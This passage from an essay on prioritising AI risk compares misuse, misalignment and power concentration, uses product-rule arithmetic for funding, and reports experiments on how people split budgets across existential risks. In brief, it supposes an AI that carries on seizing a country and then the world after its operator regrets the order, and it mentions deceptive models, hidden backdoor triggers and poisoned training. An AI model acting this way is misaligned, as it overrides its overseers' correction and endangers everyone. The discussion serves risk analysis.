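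Misuse also probably requires less capable AI. Someone planning a biological attack needs good advice more than they need an AI that makes its own plans, so Sienicki and Sienicki leave autonomy and persistence out of their misuse formula. They also treat what an attacker can achieve as depending on the attacker's own skill, the AI's help and other resources, so the level of AI required varies between attackers. A cult without any biologists might need a very capable system, while a state weapons programme might need only a better research tool. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, notes that people usually discuss AI-assisted bioweapons as a terrorist threat, but that military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons.

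An AI can also be excellent at biology but unable to take over anything. Nielsen cites AlphaFold and similar systems, which learned from public data to outperform the best human scientists on protein problems. Such specialised systems don't make plans of their own. Dangerous abilities therefore don't appear in one fixed order as AI becomes more capable.

Engineered pandemics are the most plausible counterexample to the commenter's argument. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. He bases the character on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Some members tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons, and the cult's attacks killed dozens of people. Nobody knows whether such a virus could exist, but Nielsen thinks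 there is a considerable chance that it could.

The scenario doesn't test the commenter's argument, though, because Nielsen gives the cultist a superintelligence. The scenario does show that an AI could help cause a catastrophe without being misaligned. In a real counterexample, an AI too weak to take over by itself would help cause a terminal pandemic. The evidence on whether such an AI could help is mixed. Mid-2025 models gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory, but newer models save experts a good deal of time. Nielsen warns that war and the collapse of basic services might follow a pandemic that killed 90% of people. But survivors with books, tools and working computers might well resume AI development within a few generations.

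The commenter's argument looks wrong about mass death, because a skilled group might cause it with AI far less capable than a takeover would require. It is unclear whether it is also wrong about terminal events. The argument is more convincing for an insiders' coup than for a gradual slide into dictatorship, which requires far less AI capability.

### Catastrophes with more than one cause

In his 2024 talk, Ngo, who was then at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become more independent, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful on its own. After that first instruction, events may look the same as if the AI had chosen the goal itself. He suggested talking instead about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately. In his view, outsiders often won't know, and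 usually won't need to know, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

Much of the defensive work is the same for misaligned AI as for people who misuse or sabotage AI. A company that monitors its AI for suspicious behaviour needs many of the same systems to monitor its users. A trigger that a saboteur has hidden in a model is hard to find for much the same reasons as a deceptive model's planned change of behaviour. One AI might also corrupt another with a message, as a human user can with a manipulative prompt.

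The division still matters for predicting what would happen if alignment succeeded. Better alignment gives a human leader more reliable followers, but successful alignment would have prevented a coalition led by an AI from forming. Ngo's proposal is therefore more useful for stopping an attack than for comparing the pathways.

An attempt to concentrate power can also turn into a misaligned takeover partway through. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI shares its operator's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it keeps up as those goals change. Suppose a general orders a statically aligned AI to seize the country and later regrets it, but the AI carries on and eventually takes over the world. Unless the general's control had already become permanent, this disaster counts as misalignment, even though it would never have happened without the general.

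Some disagreements about such cases are only about words. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that AI should follow democratically determined values, and that making it obey individuals first may increase the risk of a misalignment catastrophe. On this view, a dictator's perfectly obedient AI could count as misaligned with society. Most other writers would call this misuse or power concentration.

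A rule that assigns each catastrophe to one pathway is still useful because it makes the crude risks add up to the total, but it does not separate the causes. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about a different division, between existential outcomes that follow a civilisation-wide catastrophe and those that don't. No outcome can belong to both groups, yet the mechanisms behind the groups can affect each other. For example, a gradual loss of human influence might weaken the institutions that would otherwise contain a disaster.

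Suppose that, out of 100 catastrophes, 50 involve only misalignment, 20 involve only misuse, and 30 need both. In one of those 30, a terrorist might tell an AI agent to attack one country, and the agent might then go much further than instructed. A forecaster who classifies the mixed cases by what the AI was doing at the end would attribute 80% of the catastrophes to misalignment and 20% to misuse. But preventing all misuse would stop 50 of the 100, and preventing all misalignment would stop 80, assuming that nothing else ended those worlds later. These figures add up to 130 because either measure would stop the 30 mixed cases.

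When risks compete, removing a pathway often prevents fewer catastrophes than its share suggests. Mixed causes have the opposite effect, so if misuse often helps to cause misalignment, removing misuse may prevent more than its share. For example, according to Grey and Segerie, somebody could corrupt an AI's training and leave it with goals that its developers never intended.

A shared cause does not by itself make one pathway affect another. If a race between companies leads one to let terrorists use its model and another to build a misaligned model, stopping the terrorists leaves the second company's model just as dangerous. Slowing the race could prevent both disasters, though a table that divides the risk among pathways would not list the race as one of them.

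## What a small share implies for priorities

People who fund or do work on AI risk can rarely remove a pathway. At best they lower its risk by a few percentage points, so to set priorities they need to know how much a one-point reduction in each risk is worth. A pathway's share of the total risk is a poor guide to that value.

### What one percentage point is worth

In the earlier two-stage example, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving misalignment and a 50% chance of surviving misuse and power concentration. If the two are independent, the chance of surviving both is 5%. A programme that raises the chance of surviving misalignment by five points, to 15%, raises overall survival to 7.5%, while one that raises the chance of surviving the other pathways by five points, to 55%, raises it to only 5.5%.

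Out of 1,000 histories, each programme rescues 50 from the danger it addresses. Half of the histories rescued from misaligned AI also get past misuse and power concentration, so 25 survive. Of the 50 rescued from misuse and power concentration, misaligned AI ends 45, and only 5 survive. If A is the chance of surviving misalignment and B the chance of surviving the other pathways, a small gain of x points

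- in A adds x × B to overall survival
- in B adds x × A to overall survival

A point off one risk is therefore worth the chance of surviving the other. With these numbers, a point off misalignment is worth five times as much as a point off the other pathways. (If the dangers are correlated, B has to be the chance of surviving the other pathways in worlds that survive misalignment.)

People who make the preemption claim want to give misalignment this kind of priority, but the calculation doesn't use the claim, because 0.15 times 0.5 is the same whichever danger comes first. Changing the order raised the other pathways' share of the risk from 5% to 53% but did not change the five-to-one ratio. Pessimists about alignment can therefore defend their priority without saying anything about timing, and showing that misuse would come first does not refute their defense.

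The two kinds of work also make each other more valuable. Raising both chances by five points gives 15% × 55%, or 8.25%, a gain of 3.25 points. This is slightly more than the 3 points gained by adding the separate improvements.

The same rule can favour what looks like the smaller improvement. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%, because the first change more than doubles the overall chance and the second just doubles it.

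### How people divide a budget

Elga and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a budget among several independent risks, then tested whether people come close to it. They assume that each dollar spent on a given risk adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of surviving it. For each risk, they divide the current chance of survival by the number of points the whole budget would add. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. That ratio rises as the chance of survival improves, and once it reaches the next-lowest ratio, the two risks should share any further money equally.

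Suppose the whole budget could add 40 points to either survival chance in the two-stage example. The ratios are 10/40 for misalignment and 50/40 for the other pathways, so all the money should go to reducing misalignment risk. Both chances are then 50%, and overall survival is 25%. An even split would give 30% × 70%, or 21%.

In November 2023, 783 Americans completed an online experiment in which they played the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. They divided a hypothetical $100 million among three projects, each meant to prevent a different disaster, with the goal of minimising the chance that any of the three disasters happened. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much that probability would fall if the whole budget went to the project meant to prevent it. Each person solved six problems from a set of 120 and explained each answer in writing.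 Elga and colleagues had recruited 1,199 people but kept only those who finished and passed a catch trial, a question that checked whether they were following the task.

Participants spread their money too evenly. On a measure of spread that runs from 0 (everything in one project) to 1.10 (an equal three-way split), the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Participants rightly gave more money to projects where it achieved more, but they took too little account of how likely humanity was to survive each disaster.

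To measure this, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula with one weight for the chance of survival and another for how much money achieves. The weights that best matched participants' answers were 0.97 for survival and 2.39 for what money achieves, while those that best matched the ideal allocations were 3.63 and 2.98. Participants therefore gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it needed. They had not misread the task as maximising the sum of the three survival chances, because someone doing that would put everything into the project where money achieves most.

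In January 2024, Elga and colleagues gave the same problems to new participants in two other forms. One group of 797 saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance, which spared them the hardest part of the calculation. Neither form helped. The average allocations correlated strongly with those in the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90), and the weight on survival was even lower, at 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% failed the catch trial in that group, compared with about 34% in the others. (The study also reports t-tests that found no difference in average allocation between the three forms. They could not have found one, because three shares of a budget always average a third.)

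People make a similar mistake when their own money is at stake. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of losing their whole bonus and the chance to earn more. They could pay to halve that round's risk. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and lost everything more often than they would have with the best strategy.

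If funders have the same habit, even those who expect alignment to fail will divide their money too evenly between misalignment and the other pathways. But the participants in the allocation experiment were ordinary Americans considering abstract disasters, and Elga and colleagues want it repeated with policymakers. The experiment also didn't specify the order in which the disasters would strike, so it didn't test the researchers' suspicion that people may favour the more imminent risk regardless of its probability. Such a preference could affect how people choose between a pandemic they fear next year and a superintelligence they expect in ten years.

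Elga and colleagues recommend that decision makers compare whole budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk, instead of judging projects one at a time. A pessimist choosing between the two five-point programmes would then see estimated reductions of 2.5 and 0.5 points and would not need to know the product rule.

### When all the risks are small

When Elga posted the study on the EA Forum, a commenter objected that its example was unrealistically dire. The three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so humanity had less than a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. The commenter thinks near-term extinction is very unlikely from any cause. If so, one can simply add up the reductions in the separate risks and spend the money wherever a dollar reduces risk the most.

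Elga agreed, and worked out how much difference the product rule makes with two risks. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one and a 99% chance of surviving the other, a small increase in the 90% chance is worth 10% more than an equal increase in the 99% chance. With chances of 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. According to Elga, Toby Ord also notes in Appendix D of *The Precipice* that the effect is very small when every risk is close to zero.

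Ord's estimates are in this range, with a 90% chance of surviving unaligned AI and a 96.7% chance of surviving engineered pandemics. Reducing the AI risk by one percentage point is then worth about 7% more than reducing the pandemic risk by one point. Nobody can predict the results of research or regulation to within 7%, so a funder who shares Ord's view can ignore the product rule and ask only which project would reduce its risk more. A funder who believes the two-stage example can't ignore the rule, because there a one-point reduction in misalignment risk is worth 400% more than the same reduction in the other risk.

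### How much a unit of effort buys

Reducing misalignment risk by five percentage points may take far more effort than reducing misuse risk by the same amount. Tractability is how much a unit of effort raises the chance of survival, and the product rule shows how much more tractable the other pathways would have to be to justify putting the effort there. In this table, the chance of surviving those other pathways is fixed at 50%.

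| Chance of surviving misalignment | One point off misalignment adds | One point off the other pathways adds | Points off the other pathways that match one off misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

If a virologist could lower the risk of misuse by six percentage points with the effort it would take to lower the risk of misalignment by one, they should keep working on misuse when the chance of surviving misalignment is 10%, but switch to misalignment when it is 1%.

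In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a rule for when nobody knows which risks are more tractable: the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to the total. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote as an exercise in testing influential texts, praises his mathematics of combined risks but complains that he hardly tries to estimate tractability. Its authors also traced the rule to an article that states it as a conjecture, without proof. (For small risks, the rule does follow if each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of its original size.)

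Ord's rule works badly for pessimists because a pathway's contribution can depend on what comes first. In the two-stage example, if "contribution" means crude risk, misuse and power concentration get 5% of the budget when superintelligence comes first and 53% when it comes second, even though lowering a given risk by one percentage point is equally valuable in either order. If "contribution" means how much total risk would fall without the pathway, they get 10% in either order.

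According to the critique, AI risk may be less tractable than biological risk. Nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, and researchers disagree about when it might happen and how fast. Biologists understand pandemics fairly well, and most of the remaining work is engineering, regulation and policy. This argument is based on how well people understand each risk, and it doesn't measure what money achieves in either field. It also compares AI only with pandemics, so it doesn't show that power concentration is tractable.

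With the two-stage numbers, work on the other pathways would have to be at least five times as tractable as work on misalignment to take priority. A gap that large is plausible. If Yudkowsky is right that more money for existing alignment research would achieve little, that money could easily be better spent on misuse research. He prefers a halt to AI development, which would raise the chance of surviving misalignment without relying on alignment research and would probably also make some kinds of misuse harder.

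It is also doubtful that a unit of effort adds a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of survival when that chance is very low. Yudkowsky measures progress in log odds, so each doubling of the odds counts as an equal step. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%.

Suppose that equal effort doubles the odds of surviving either danger, rather than adding the same number of percentage points to each chance. Doubling the odds for misalignment raises the chance of surviving it from 10% to 18.2%, and overall survival from 5% to 9.1%. Doubling the odds for the other pathways raises the chance of surviving them from 50% to 66.7%, and overall survival to 6.7%. The gain from work on misalignment is then about two and a half times as large as the gain from work on the other pathways, instead of five times. If the chance of surviving misalignment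 is only 1%, the ratio is about three instead of fifty, and it barely changes if that chance is lower still. Extreme pessimism about misalignment therefore makes an overwhelming case for alignment work only if a percentage point is no harder to gain when the chance of survival is near zero than when it is higher.

### Planning for worlds where alignment succeeds

A biosecurity researcher who expects alignment to fail might reason as follows. "If alignment fails, everyone dies whatever I do, so I should plan only for worlds where it succeeds. In those worlds, misuse and power concentration have a 50% chance of ruining everything, so they deserve my full effort."

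This is a good way to choose between two projects on misuse. If one takes ten points off the risk and the other takes off five, then with a 10% chance of surviving misalignment, they add 1 point and 0.5 points to overall survival. The first project is twice as good however likely alignment is to succeed. It also works for anyone who cannot contribute to alignment. The researcher should also design the work for the worlds where it can matter, including those in which powerful AI does what its owners ask.

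The reasoning fails if the researcher then uses it to compare misuse work with alignment work. Alignment succeeds in only one in ten worlds, so reducing misuse risk by ten points in those worlds reduces overall risk by one point. An alignment researcher could equally ignore every world in which misuse kills everyone. Both researchers have to count all the worlds to compare the two kinds of work fairly.

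In a post in April 2022, Yudkowsky criticized a related habit, adopting a doubtful plan because everyone is doomed if it fails. He thought such an argument could justify at most one improbable assumption, and that people who make one soon make more. He urged people who expect doom to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving humanity's odds, however slightly, without deceiving themselves about how bad those odds are. He also thought that if humanity does survive, it will probably be through some unexpected piece of luck, which people who have faced the facts will be best placed to use. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, but *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, takes most of it seriously because Yudkowsky has made the same points on other days.

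*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* describes the usual targets of its criticism as alignment schemes that avoid the hard part of the problem and reckless plans likely to make things worse. Work on misuse is neither, but the people doing it can still make plans that depend on several assumptions at once. Suppose a biosecurity researcher assumes that alignment succeeds (10%), that its developers then share the technology widely (30%), and that governments still have ten years to prepare (30%). Only 0.9% of worlds fit all three. A plan that cuts the remaining risk in those worlds by 50 percentage points adds 0.45 points to overall survival, while a measure that cuts risk by only 10 points wherever alignment succeeds adds 1 point.

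People can also forget that an assumption was unlikely. The “Cope” essay describes an informal exercise in which people planned solutions to puzzles. Several times, someone said that the puzzle was impossible unless some assumption held, often adding that they wouldn't normally think it likely, and then gave it a 70% chance of being true. Puzzles are more deliberately misleading than most real problems. But if the biosecurity researcher made the same mistake and treated the 10% chance of surviving misalignment as 70%, reducing the risk from the other pathways by one point would seem to add 0.7 points to overall survival. Reducing misalignment risk by one point would still add only 0.5, so the priorities would reverse without any new evidence.

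The "outs" in the title of the reply to Yudkowsky are the cards that could still win a game for a losing player. A good player plans for drawing one, while remembering that it probably won't happen. The reply distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right for humanity to survive at all. According to the reply, it is reasonable to work on one of the necessary things even if the others will probably go wrong. Preventing terminal misuse is necessary, so the biosecurity researcher can work on it without believing that alignment is likely to succeed.

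Several commenters objected to the card-game comparison because a player can count the winning cards left in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. The objection matters for anyone who plans only for aligned superintelligence, because humanity could also avoid misalignment by never building superintelligence. Suppose each route accounts for half of the 10% chance of avoiding a misalignment catastrophe. Suppose also that an agreement on who controls an aligned superintelligence would reduce the remaining risk by ten percentage points if one were built. The agreement would then add half a point to overall survival, but someone who ignored the possibility of a halt would count it as a full point.

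Whether work on alignment or on misuse is more valuable depends on how often each would change the outcome. Suppose that, whatever anyone does, alignment will fail in 88% of worlds and succeed in 10%, and that in the remaining 2% it will succeed only if a research programme goes ahead. If half of that 2% also survive the other pathways, the programme adds one percentage point to overall survival. A misuse programme adds the same amount if it reduces the risk by ten percentage points in the 10% of worlds where alignment succeeds anyway. If the alignment programme would be decisive in 4% of worlds, it is worth twice as much as the misuse programme, and if it would be decisive in only 0.5%, it is worth a quarter as much. Two people who agree that alignment is about 90% likely to fail can therefore have opposite priorities because they disagree about how often a good programme would prevent that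 failure.

The order of arrival doesn't change what a point is worth, but it does affect when to spend the money. To guard against people misusing an aligned superintelligence, funders could hold back $100 million until they know whether alignment has succeeded. With a 10% chance of success, they would expect to spend only $10 million for the same protection. Waiting doesn't work for an AI-assisted pandemic that could strike before superintelligence, or for the power-sharing agreements that, according to Forethought, people can reach only in advance.
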